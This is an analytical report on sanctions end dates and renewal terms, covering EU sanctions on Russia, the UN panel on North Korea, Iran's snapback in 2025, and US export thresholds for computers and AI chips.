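If the sanctions lapsed, items on the EU's dual-use control list would still need a licence for export to Russia, as they do for other countries outside the EU, and each government could keep refusing to grant one. Most of the ordinary chips that Russia puts into missiles and drones are not on that list, so the sanctions are the main barrier to selling them to Russia.

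### How the term became six months

The sanctions initially ran for one year, until 31 July 2015, and the decision imposing them required a review by 31 October 2014. A senior EU diplomat told The Moscow Times (2014) that governments needed to keep the politics under review and to "provide legal certainty".

In March 2015 the EU's leaders linked the sanctions' duration to the Minsk agreements, a ceasefire deal for eastern Ukraine that the parties were supposed to carry out by the end of the year. Fortune's *EU gets round its problem with extending sanctions on Russia* (2015) described the link as a formula that seemed to avoid the need for unanimity. But the link was only a political promise, and every government still had to agree to each extension. That June, member states' ambassadors extended the sanctions by six months, to 31 January 2016, according to DW's *EU governments to extend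 Russia sanctions* (2015). The shorter term fitted the Minsk timetable. The parties missed the Minsk deadline, but the EU kept the six-month term for another decade.

Some governments tried to lengthen the renewal interval. In December 2016 Poland proposed a full year, at a time when it and others worried that Donald Trump, the US president-elect, might ease the pressure on Russia. RFE/RL reported that Italy was among the countries that objected. Donald Tusk, who chaired the summit, said it had been clear from the start that only the current format was possible. Changing the interval required unanimity, so governments that wanted frequent renewals could insist on them.

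Russia had an incentive to influence doubtful governments before each renewal date. *Consensus against all odds* (Portela, Pospieszna and colleagues, 2020) describes how it courted sympathetic governments and parties and banned food imports in a way that hurt vulnerable EU economies. Leaders in Spain, Greece, Bulgaria and Italy publicly criticised the sanctions, but none refused to renew them.

Portela and colleagues attribute this partly to procedure. Heads of government kept the decision for themselves instead of leaving it to ministers. The German chancellor and French president reported on the Minsk agreements, and the others then renewed the sanctions without the substantive debate that an end date is supposed to prompt. One diplomat told the researchers that the lack of discussion in the responsible working group was a good thing because it preserved the consensus.

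Domestic politics is the other part of the explanation. Polish fruit growers and exporters lost money, which restrained a government that wanted harsher sanctions. In Spain, business and the public disliked the sanctions, but the main parties gave them moderate support, partly because Spain has its own separatist movements and they did not want to condone the annexation of Crimea. Both governments could therefore accept the existing package. Two countries are a small sample, and Portela and colleagues find only limited support for their theory in the Spanish case. Their account does explain why leaders complained about the sanctions and then voted to renew them, and an official they interviewed said the complaints were meant for the audience at home.

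### Hungary's hold-ups in 2025

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, made the most serious threat to the sectoral sanctions in January 2025. They were due to expire on the 31st, together with the freeze on €210 billion of Russian central bank assets. Orbán first argued that Trump's return to office called for a rethink. A week before the deadline, according to Euronews (2025), he linked the renewal to a dispute with Ukraine, which had let an agreement to carry Russian gas to Central Europe lapse on 1 January. Orbán wanted the gas to flow again.

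The frozen assets made a lapse much more expensive for everyone else. The EU and the United States had arranged a large loan to Ukraine that depended on the income from those assets, and without the freeze Western governments might have had to cover it themselves, according to Euronews. As a fallback, officials considered an 81-year-old wartime decree that would have let the king of Belgium block the transfer of assets to Russia, according to Fortune (2025). The decree might have protected the assets, but it would not have kept the technology bans in force.

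Foreign ministers renewed the sanctions on 27 January, and in return the European Commission issued a statement. According to The Moscow Times' *EU Renews Russia Sanctions After Hungary Stalling*, the Commission was willing to include Hungary and Slovakia in talks with Ukraine on gas supplies and would ask Ukraine for assurances about oil pipelines. Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said his country had received the guarantees it had requested. E&E News' *Hungary backs down in EU Russia sanctions standoff* called the statement noncommittal. Daily News Hungary's *EU sanctions against Russia* reported that Péter Magyar, then an opposition politician, said it was worth as much as a coffee in a Brussels cafeteria. Magyar was Orbán's main rival and had reason to belittle the deal, but the statement did not oblige Ukraine to supply the gas Orbán had demanded.

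Orbán may have settled for so little because he had lost his political cover. Days before the renewal, Trump had threatened Russia with new US sanctions. Experts cited by DW thought the threat had probably surprised Orbán.

Hungary did better in March 2025, when a separate set of sanctions, which too had a six-month term, came up for renewal. These sanctions freeze the assets of individuals and organisations and ban the individuals from travelling to the EU. Hungary vetoed the extension three times in one week, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom by Hungary's Orbán* (2025). Hungary wanted several people taken off the list, including Russia's sports minister and a sister of the mining tycoon Alisher Usmanov. The other members removed both and kept more than 2,400 names.

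The difference probably lies in what Hungary asked for. The Council could remove a few names by itself without giving up much, whereas only Ukraine could restart the gas flow. Portela and colleagues mention an earlier case that fits this pattern, in which Hungary blocked the renewal of an arms embargo on Belarus until the other members exempted one category of weapons.

Governments can also use their veto when no deadline is approaching. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that in June 2025 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, allowed the sectoral sanctions to continue but blocked a new package over his concerns about gas. Existing sanctions stay in force if a new package fails, so Fico could hold out without being blamed for their collapse.

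### Taking the frozen assets out of the cycle

In December 2025 the EU stopped relying on unanimous renewal to keep the Russian central bank's money frozen. It instead used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and needs only a qualified majority. According to Euronews, governments wanted to remove the regular risk of a veto and to stop the United States from taking control of the funds and using them in a peace settlement with Russia.

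*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025) prohibits any transfer of the assets to Russia's central bank or bodies acting for it. It describes the ban as temporary but sets no end date. The ban is to end once Russia has stopped the war, paid Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without harming the EU's economy, and ceased to pose a serious risk to that economy. The Commission must review the regulation every 12 months, starting by 31 December 2026.

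The EU thus replaced a sunset clause with a mandatory periodic review. Before, a government that wanted to release the assets only had to refuse a renewal. Now it has to persuade the Commission to propose an amendment and then win a qualified majority for it.

The European Commission justified the step by arguing that the new regulation protects the EU's economic stability, and so has a different purpose from the sanctions. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is still mainly foreign policy and that using a majority vote for it violates the EU treaties. The condition about reparations and the worry about an American peace plan support this criticism. But the regulation also gives economic reasons at length, including the cost to EU governments of a longer war and of Russian sabotage. SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, also sees a risk that governments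 strongly opposed to the step might retaliate by blocking other decisions that need unanimity.

The bans on technology exports still had to be renewed every six months. A later veto would still have ended them, but it would no longer have released the €210 billion, so the other governments had less to lose if the bans lapsed.

### The renewals of 2026

The EU renewed three sets of Russia-related sanctions in the first half of 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) extended the measures covering Russian-held areas of eastern and southern Ukraine, which already had a one-year term.

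| Sanctions | Renewed | New end date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic restrictions on Russian-held areas of four Ukrainian regions | February 2026 | 24 February 2027 | One year |
| Asset freezes and travel bans on listed individuals and organisations | 14 March 2026 | 15 September 2026 | Six months |
| Sectoral sanctions, including the technology bans | 25 June 2026 | 31 July 2027 | One year |

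Before the March renewal, member states again argued over who should stay on the sanctions list. The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *EU Member States agree to extend sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that Latvia opposed politically motivated attempts to remove people, and that the members agreed only after intensive negotiations. They evidently renewed the list again in September, because Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board reports that the Council was still amending it on 16 November.

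In June the EU extended its sectoral sanctions on Russia by 12 months, rather than a shorter term, for the first time since 2014. Hungary and Slovakia had insisted on six months, but neither objected this time, according to Meduza's *EU leaders agree to extend sanctions on Russia for a full year* (2026). Ukrainska Pravda's *EU leaders agree to extend sanctions against Russia for longer period* (2026) credits Orbán's defeat in Hungary's election that spring with making the change possible, and notes that the shorter term had given individual governments room to negotiate.

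The longer term halves how often a state can hold up renewal, but it does not stop states from blocking new sanctions. In July 2026 several governments threatened to veto the next package to protect national interests. Liboreiro and Bertuzzi (2026) report in *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* that the members agreed on it only after weakening it considerably. Orbán had already left office, so he was not the only source of such threats.

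### The expert panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council began to impose sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. They ban the supply of nuclear and missile technology, weapons, industrial machinery and much else. The sanctions have no end date and, unlike the restrictions on Iran, no snapback rule. To lift or loosen them, the Council has to pass a new resolution, which any of its five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto.

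In 2009 the Council set up a panel of experts to investigate violations. The panel, which grew to eight members, examined shipping records, bank transfers, weapons debris and computer thefts, and reported to a committee of all the Council's members. It had no power to punish anyone. Each mandate lasted about a year, and the Council renewed it every year from 2010 to 2023.

The next renewal was due by 30 April 2024. By then the panel was examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions that Russia had voted for. In the negotiations, Russia asked that the sanctions, like the panel's mandate, expire unless renewed every year. The United States, which had drafted the resolution, did not agree. On 28 March, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to extend the panel's mandate. China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution.

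Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the sanctions were outdated and hurt ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel had become a tool of Western governments. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. In the panel's last days, its monitors reported that debris from a missile that hit Kharkiv, Ukraine, in January came from a North Korean weapon.

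The mandate ended on 30 April, but every ban remained legally binding. Governments still had to stop prohibited shipments, and the Council's sanctions committee continued to exist. The Council lost a body of investigators who reported to all its members, including Russia and China. A government accused of breaking the sanctions no longer had to answer findings issued in the UN's name.

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries created a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It needs no Security Council vote, so Russia cannot veto it. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. It found that North Korea had supplied Russia with at least 100 ballistic missiles, and that Russian data from their use in Ukraine had helped North Korea improve the missiles' guidance, the kind of transfer that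 the sanctions are meant to prevent.

The new team can publish evidence, but it has a weaker claim to represent the international community. All 11 of its members are American allies or close partners, which makes it easier for Russia and China to dismiss its findings. A smaller group also carried on with the Wassenaar controls that Russia blocked, and it too lost the agreement of the states outside it.

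### What the threat of lapse bought

Hungary got a vague statement on energy and had a few names removed from a list. Russia got no concession because the other members refused its demand, but it did end the panel.

Hungary's threat to end the sectoral sanctions was hard to believe because a lapse would have angered 26 partners whose votes Hungary needed on other matters, including its EU funding. Russia was better off if the panel was not renewed, because the panel was investigating Russia's arms purchases. The other states could have kept the panel only by offering Russia something it valued more than getting rid of the panel.

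The annual end date Russia asked for also mattered more than the panel, because it would have let Russia abolish the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal. Russia and China had circulated proposals to loosen the sanctions in 2019 and 2021 but never brought them to a vote, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed them. The three governments would have given up this power to block changes in exchange for one more year of monitoring, so it made sense for them to let the panel go.

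The sanctioned countries gained little from either expiry date. The EU's technology bans have applied to Russian importers without a break since 2014, and North Korea is still subject to all of the UN's technology bans. A sanctioned country needs a government with a vote to oppose renewal on its behalf, and that government may be more interested in what it can get for itself.

### Whether short terms won consent

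EU members had already adopted the sanctions with a one-year term before the six-month term was introduced. The usual defence of short terms, that reluctant governments would not otherwise have agreed to the measures, therefore cannot be right as it stands for the six-month term. Members adopted the sanctions within two weeks of the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, which probably did more to overcome their doubts than any drafting could have. The one-year limit may still have helped, but the diplomat's comment in 2014 shows only that governments wanted a chance to reconsider, not that any of them would have refused without one.

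The defence is stronger for the years that followed. Italy resisted a longer term in 2016, and Hungary and Slovakia did so later, so these governments clearly valued the chance to reconsider twice a year. Yet they kept agreeing to renew. From 2015 to 2025 the EU extended the sectoral sanctions 22 times by six months without a gap, and from 2022 it also added successive packages of new bans. If these governments agreed only because the term was short, that concession did little harm until 2025. RUSI, a British defence think tank, had warned in 2016 that the EU might tire first and compromise without getting anything from Russia, but that did not happen with the renewals.

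Nobody can show that the same governments would have refused a longer term if the others had offered nothing else. Spain and Greece also disliked the sanctions, and Portela and colleagues explain the two countries' votes without mentioning the length of the term.

The North Korean case counts against the defence that end dates help win the votes of reluctant states. Russia and China were reluctant to put pressure on North Korea, yet they voted for every major round of sanctions between 2006 and 2017, and none of those rounds had an end date. Instead of end dates, they obtained weaker measures, such as a cap on oil deliveries where the United States had first sought a full embargo. The panel's mandate did last only one year, but most UN sanctions panels have limited mandates, so this was probably routine and not a concession to Russia or China.

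## Iran: restrictions with end dates and automatic return

In 2015, the Security Council adopted a snapback rule for Iran under which a veto could restore old sanctions, whereas Russia's veto ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea. The rule was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and France, Germany and Britain (the E3) invoked it seven weeks before that date. Iran, Russia and China maintain that the snapback never took effect.

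The rule was part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in July 2015 with France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, China and the EU. Iran accepted limits on enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. The other parties lifted sanctions in return. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and ended six earlier resolutions against Iran once the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps.

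### The timetable

Resolution 2231 replaced the old UN sanctions with narrower restrictions that ended five, eight or ten years after 18 October 2015. The limits on Iran's nuclear work were in the deal, and most of them ran from January 2016, when sanctions relief began.

| Planned end | What would end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The need for Council approval to sell Iran major weapons; restrictions on arms exports from Iran; travel bans |
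| October 2023 | The need for Council approval to supply missile technology; a call on Iran not to test missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons; asset freezes |
| October 2025 | UN control of Iran's nuclear imports; the snapback rule; the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme |
| About 2026 | A limit of 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant |
| About 2031 | A 3.67% ceiling on enrichment; a 300 kg limit on the stockpile; a ban on enrichment at the Fordow site |
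| About 2036 and 2041 | IAEA surveillance of centrifuge parts, then IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

The arms and missile restrictions would end sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Violations would not extend them unless a party invoked snapback. The parties' ministers were to meet every two years and could recommend different end dates for the UN restrictions, but only by consensus, so Iran could block any extension.

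The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits in 2019. The end dates for the UN restrictions did not change. In August 2020 the United States proposed extending the arms restrictions, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Craft (2020), the American ambassador to the UN, then asserted an "explicit right" to invoke snapback. Most Council members replied that a state that had left the deal could no longer use the deal's remedies, and the arms restrictions ended that October. The missile restrictions ended on schedule in 2023, although the EU and Britain kept similar measures under their own laws.

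### The procurement channel

Until October 2025, Iran could obtain most of the nuclear goods on the international suppliers' control lists only through a procurement channel. The exporting state sent a proposal to the Security Council, which shared it with a Joint Commission of the nuclear deal's parties, including Iran. The commission had 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, to make a recommendation.

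That recommendation then stood unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Any permanent member could veto a rejection, so Russia or China alone could protect a sale that the commission had endorsed. Sales of missile technology and major weapons instead needed the Council's approval, which a single veto could block.

Exporters also had to obtain the right to verify where and how Iran used an item, and to notify the Council within ten days of supplying it. Some equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor, did not need the Council's advance approval, but both duties still applied. Exporters hardly used the full procedure late in the deal's life. The United Nations (2022) reported that the Council had received eight new notifications since late June of that year but had approved no new proposals through the channel. American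 sanctions probably discouraged sellers more than the paperwork did.

### How snapback worked

The procedure had four steps:

1. A state taking part in the deal notified the Council of something it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Any Council member could submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one.
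3. The Council voted within 30 days of the notice.
4. If it did not adopt the draft, the six old resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The state that had complained could prevent this by reporting that the problem was resolved.

A Security Council resolution normally needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto, so a friendly permanent member can protect a state from proposed sanctions. Under snapback, the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so Britain, France or the United States could each restore the sanctions by voting no, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it. Russia and China had approved the sanctions between 2006 and 2010 but might never do so again, and snapback let Western governments lift them without needing that approval to restore them.

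Iran's sanctions relief was insecure because, for ten years, a participant could end it on 30 days' notice without having to prove a breach. Under the resolution, returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to existing contracts, provided those contracts were consistent with the old resolutions as well as the deal. Read literally, this gave no protection to contracts for anything the revived sanctions prohibited.

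Snapback would also cancel the October 2025 end date and restore the old resolutions, which had no end date. Iran had warned that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal. The E3 could therefore use snapback only once, and it was badly suited to minor breaches. This may be why they waited six years after Iran first exceeded the limits.

### August to October 2025

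Since the Israeli and American bombing of June 2025, the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile. The agency had estimated that the stockpile included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The E3 calculated from IAEA figures that Iran's enriched uranium was 48 times the deal's limit, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*.

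The E3 had to give notice by about 17 September for the 30 days to end before the rule expired. They also had a reason to act earlier, because Russia would take over the Council's presidency from South Korea in October and might have refused to put the required draft to a vote.

In July the E3 offered Iran a limited extension if it resumed negotiations. Rose (2025) reported in *France, UK and Germany ready to reimpose sanctions on Iran* that the E3 told the UN on 12 August that they would invoke snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted the extension. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied that they had any legal basis for invoking snapback. The E3 (2025) gave formal notice on 28 August, each "acting individually" as a participant in the deal.

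The E3 still offered a delay if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo, which the E3 wanted Iran to act on. According to Russia, the agreement covered all Iranian nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones.

On 19 September the Council voted on the draft to continue sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

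The E3 could have stopped the process by declaring the problem resolved, but the snapback rule would then have expired three weeks later. To gain time without losing the rule, they needed a new resolution. Russia and China proposed one that would have moved the end date to 18 April 2026, but the Council rejected it on 26 September, again by nine votes to four with two abstentions. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Russia's delegate said the draft contained virtually everything the West had asked for. The draft encouraged Iran to keep engaging with the IAEA and urged the parties to negotiate, but it did not make the extra time depend on either. Denmark, Slovenia and Sierra Leone objected to the lack of firm conditions. France's delegate said Iran had refused even a "minimal demand" for concrete steps, including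 openness about the location of 450 kg of enriched uranium, and had offered "intermediate options" instead of talks with the United States.

The six resolutions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. The EU also began restoring its own nuclear-related sanctions, and Britain reapplied 121 listings of people and organisations, according to Wired-Gov. The G7 foreign ministers welcomed the return of the resolutions. The *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called the E3's action illegal and insisted that the restrictions in Resolution 2231 would still end on 18 October. When that date came, Iran, Russia and China treated the matter as closed.

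### Two versions of the law

Russia told the Council on 9 June 2026 that the E3 could not use the deal's remedies because they had broken the deal themselves, and that they had also skipped its dispute procedure (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). Russia concluded that their letter was not a valid notice, that the vote of 19 September had no effect, and that Resolution 2231 had expired as planned. Britain and France answered that they had followed the resolution's text, that the Council had voted, and that the UN Secretariat and the IAEA both treated the old resolutions as back in force.

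The resolution's text favours the E3 on the main points. It requires only that a participant notify the Council of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance, and it "encourages" the parties to use the deal's dispute procedure without making that a condition. It does not explicitly support Russia's claim that a state in breach loses the right to complain. But the E3 had helped to weaken the case for a literal reading in 2020, when they rejected the American notice even though the resolution named the United States as a participant. Unlike the United States, however, the E3 had never left the deal.

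No court has settled the question. Britain, the EU and the United States enforce the restored sanctions, while Russia and China deny that they exist and have blocked the sanctions committee's quarterly reports. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, describes the committee as effectively unable to work. European members insisted on including the Iran committee when the Council allocated committee chairs for 2026. According to Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, Russia refused, and by August the Council had still not agreed on a chair for any committee, including those unrelated to Iran.

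Snapback had also revived a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. Nine opposing votes had been enough to restore the sanctions, but the panel's mandate needed ordinary renewal, which could be vetoed. On 17 September 2026, 11 members voted to extend it for a year and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported that the panel had never started work because the Council had not approved any of the proposed members. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by October the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body. The Associated Press had mentioned the team that replaced the North Korea panel as a possible model.

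In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Russian or Chinese support for new penalties as unlikely. Without snapback, the E3 would have faced the same obstacle to restoring UN sanctions a year earlier.

### Whether the end dates let Iran wait

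Critics of the deal, including Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, objected from the start that Iran only had to wait. They said it could benefit from sanctions relief, continue its research, and lawfully build a large enrichment industry once the limits ended. The deal's text partly supports this concern. Its preface describes a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial nuclear programme, and Iran could start making agreed numbers of advanced centrifuges, without their rotors, after eight years.

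Defenders replied that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits. Under the deal, Iran was eventually to be treated like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons, a promise that would have meant little if special restrictions never ended. In September 2025 Iran's ambassador called the timelines "binding commitments, painstakingly negotiated". By then Iran benefited from the dates, so his statement is weak evidence of what it would have refused in 2015. Iran might have accepted longer terms then.

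Defenders also pointed out that the inspection duties would outlast the main limits by up to ten years, and that Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. After eight years, Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and the United States was to seek legislation ending many of its sanctions. The American withdrawal undermined both the lasting inspection and the lasting sanctions relief that these steps were meant to secure.

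The critics' main prediction remains untested because Iran exceeded the nuclear limits long before they were due to end. China blames the American withdrawal, which deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits, while France blames Iran's own choices and points to proposals made in 2021 and 2022 for reviving the deal. The critics were right on the narrower point that Iran gained from the expiry of the arms and missile restrictions while it was breaking the nuclear limits. Long inspection duties have also proved less useful than the defenders expected, because a monitoring duty that runs until about 2041 achieves little when inspectors cannot get in.

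### What the October deadline changed

The American withdrawal, Iran's enrichment to 60% and the attacks of June 2025 also helped cause the crisis. All three came before the E3 gave notice, and none depended on the end date. Sanctions relief was still in force when Israel and the United States attacked in June, so there is little reason to think six more months of it would have prevented the war that began in February 2026.

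The deadline explains why the E3 acted when they did. If they had let it pass, any new UN sanctions would have needed Russian and Chinese consent. Britain's delegate warned that continuing the relief would have "permanently terminated" the six resolutions and taken Iran's nuclear programme off the Council's agenda. The E3's offers of an extension suggest they would have preferred to keep the threat without carrying it out.

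An extension would have kept Iran under the threat of renewed UN sanctions for longer, and to get it Iran would have had to accept inspections and talks with the United States, which had just bombed it. If Iran could keep the E3 negotiating until mid-September, they would no longer be able to carry out the threat. American sanctions already deterred many foreign companies from trading with Iran, so the return of UN sanctions probably worried it less than the E3 hoped. Both sides thought more time would be useful, but they disagreed about what Iran should do to get it.

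Resolution 2231's end date also deepened the legal split. Russia and China could have disputed the E3's notice without it, but the date let them also argue that the Council had agreed ten years earlier to close the matter on 18 October 2025.

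## US laws that set dates for changing computing thresholds

The dates in Resolution 2231 ended restrictions on Iran. In computer export laws, the US Congress has more often used dates to control when officials may change a licensing threshold. It did this for high-performance computers in 1997, and several bills introduced since 2025 would do the same for AI chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were close to adding one of these bills to the annual defence bill.

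### The computer rules of 1998

The 1995 licence threshold of 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) applied to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia, while civilian buyers there could receive machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Congress tightened these rules after learning that Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of about 50 countries. Officials then had ten days to demand a licence application.

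The president could raise the threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of similar computers from other countries, the military uses of the faster machines, and the effect of those uses on American security. The notification rule had no end date, and an increase did not need Congress's approval. Congress could pass a law blocking the increase during the 180 days, but the president could veto it.

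| President announced | New threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The threshold rose 95-fold in 30 months. Some increase was unavoidable, because ordinary desktop computers were passing the original limit. Intel's one-gigahertz Pentium III, a desktop processor released in March 2000, was rated at about 2,300 MTOPS, more than the limit Congress had set for high-performance computers little more than two years earlier.

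Because of the waiting period, each new threshold was nearly out of date when it took effect. The 6,500 threshold took effect in January 2000, and President Clinton announced its replacement, 12,500, on 1 February. The 12,500 threshold took effect in August, the same month he announced an increase to 28,000. Congress then cut the waiting period to 60 days in the defence act for fiscal 2001.

Officials based the later increases on servers with many processors, which they expected manufacturers to be selling widely within months. Single processors did not improve nearly fast enough to explain these increases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, objected to the officials' reasoning. In 2002 it examined the case for going from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS and found that the president's report dealt mainly with how available such computers would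 be. The report did not fully analyse their military uses or their effect on national security, although the law required both. GAO also doubted the measure itself, because a limit on each machine would not stop a buyer from linking many small computers into a cluster.

The increases went ahead anyway. The law required presidents to justify each change, but only Congress could reject a poor justification, and only by passing another law. The review delayed the changes by two to six months, and there is little sign that it improved them.

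### Four bills for AI chips

The current measure, TPP, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000. Most of the bills also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to cover small chips that a buyer could combine.

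New chips have kept exceeding these thresholds too. Two of the bills use a threshold of 4,800, just below the score of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020. The B200, announced less than four years after the A100, is about seven times as powerful.

The table compares four bills. For the AI OVERWATCH Act it uses the Senate version of April 2026.

| Bill | Main restriction | End date | When officials may change the thresholds |
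|---|---|---|---|
| No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act (H.R. 5022) | Congress must approve each export to China | Three years after enactment | No separate date |
| SAFE Chips Act (S. 3374) | Commerce must refuse all licences for covered chips | None | 30 months after enactment |
| RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879) | Commerce must refuse all licences for covered chips | Five years after enactment | 24 months after enactment |
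| AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) | Commerce must refuse licences for the most powerful chips and give Congress 30 days' notice of others | None | 24 months after a strategy report |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) is the shortest-lived bill and the strictest about individual sales. The Commerce Secretary and the heads of the defence, energy, state and intelligence agencies would first have to find that an export is in the national interest. Both houses of Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution approving that particular export before the sale could go ahead. The bill makes exceptions for humanitarian exports, American diplomatic posts and returned repairs.

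By contrast, the AI OVERWATCH Act would allow sales of lower-tier chips, such as the H200, to go ahead if Congress did nothing. The Commerce Department would first send two congressional committees copies of the application and the proposed licence, with certifications about military use, American supply and national security. It could issue the licence 30 days later, or 60 days later if it sent the papers between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away.

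Congress would rarely be able to stop one. The procedure comes from the Arms Export Control Act, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). None has blocked a sale, because the president can veto the resolution. The chip bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), gave such resolutions priority on the floor of both houses. Later drafts made blocking harder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered in June, kept the resolutions but dropped the priority. Without priority, opponents can delay a resolution until the 30 days run out, much as four Senate chairmen held up the export bill of 1999.

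A notice requirement can still have an effect. Khawam points out that the more useful oversight of arms sales happens before the formal notice, when committee staff ask questions in confidence and the State Department usually waits to send it until they are satisfied. He doubts that the same practice would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with it.

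### How the lock-in periods would work

The 1998 law delayed every change by a few months but allowed as many as the president wanted. Three of the chip bills would instead forbid any change for two years or more, then allow changes after about a month's notice. A freeze that long can leave a threshold outdated when technology moves quickly. All five increases in the computer threshold came within 30 months, which is how long the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would forbid changes. If Congress had imposed a 30-month freeze in July 1999, the threshold would have stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2002, when ordinary desktop computers were well above it.

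That comparison does not show that a lock would be a mistake for AI chips. A low computer threshold burdened exporters with paperwork for machines that anyone could buy, whereas the sponsors of the chip bills want to keep China behind the best American hardware. A threshold that stays fixed while chips improve serves that purpose. It becomes a problem if it starts to cover chips that no longer matter.

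The locks on thresholds also restrict loosening more than tightening. Under the SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, a covered chip is one that falls under control-list entry 3A090 or exceeds one of the bill's numerical thresholds. The bills tie several other definitions to the rules on a stated date, but not this one, so the ban or notice requirement would apparently apply to a chip as soon as the Commerce Department added it to 3A090. A chip that the department removed from 3A090 would still be covered if it exceeded one of the thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *RESTRICT Act* (2025) instead freezes the list as it stood on 1 January 2025, though it also covers chips that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar".

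Once a lock ends, each bill sets different conditions for a change:

- Under the RESTRICT Act, the official in charge of export controls would have to consult two committees 30 days ahead, and the change must have no adverse effect on national security.
- Under the SAFE Chips Act, a committee of officials from several departments would have to approve the change by majority vote. The Commerce Secretary would then brief Congress on how the resulting sales would affect China's AI companies and its military.
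- The AI OVERWATCH Act combines the security condition, the consultation and an interdepartmental vote, and adds an updated strategy report.

These votes are weaker safeguards than they look because the officials on both committees work for the same president, and a determined president could probably get a majority. GAO's experience with computer thresholds also suggests that a required analysis can be thin and still serve its purpose. The SAFE Chips Act would require more specific analysis than the 1998 law did, so gaps would at least be easier to see.

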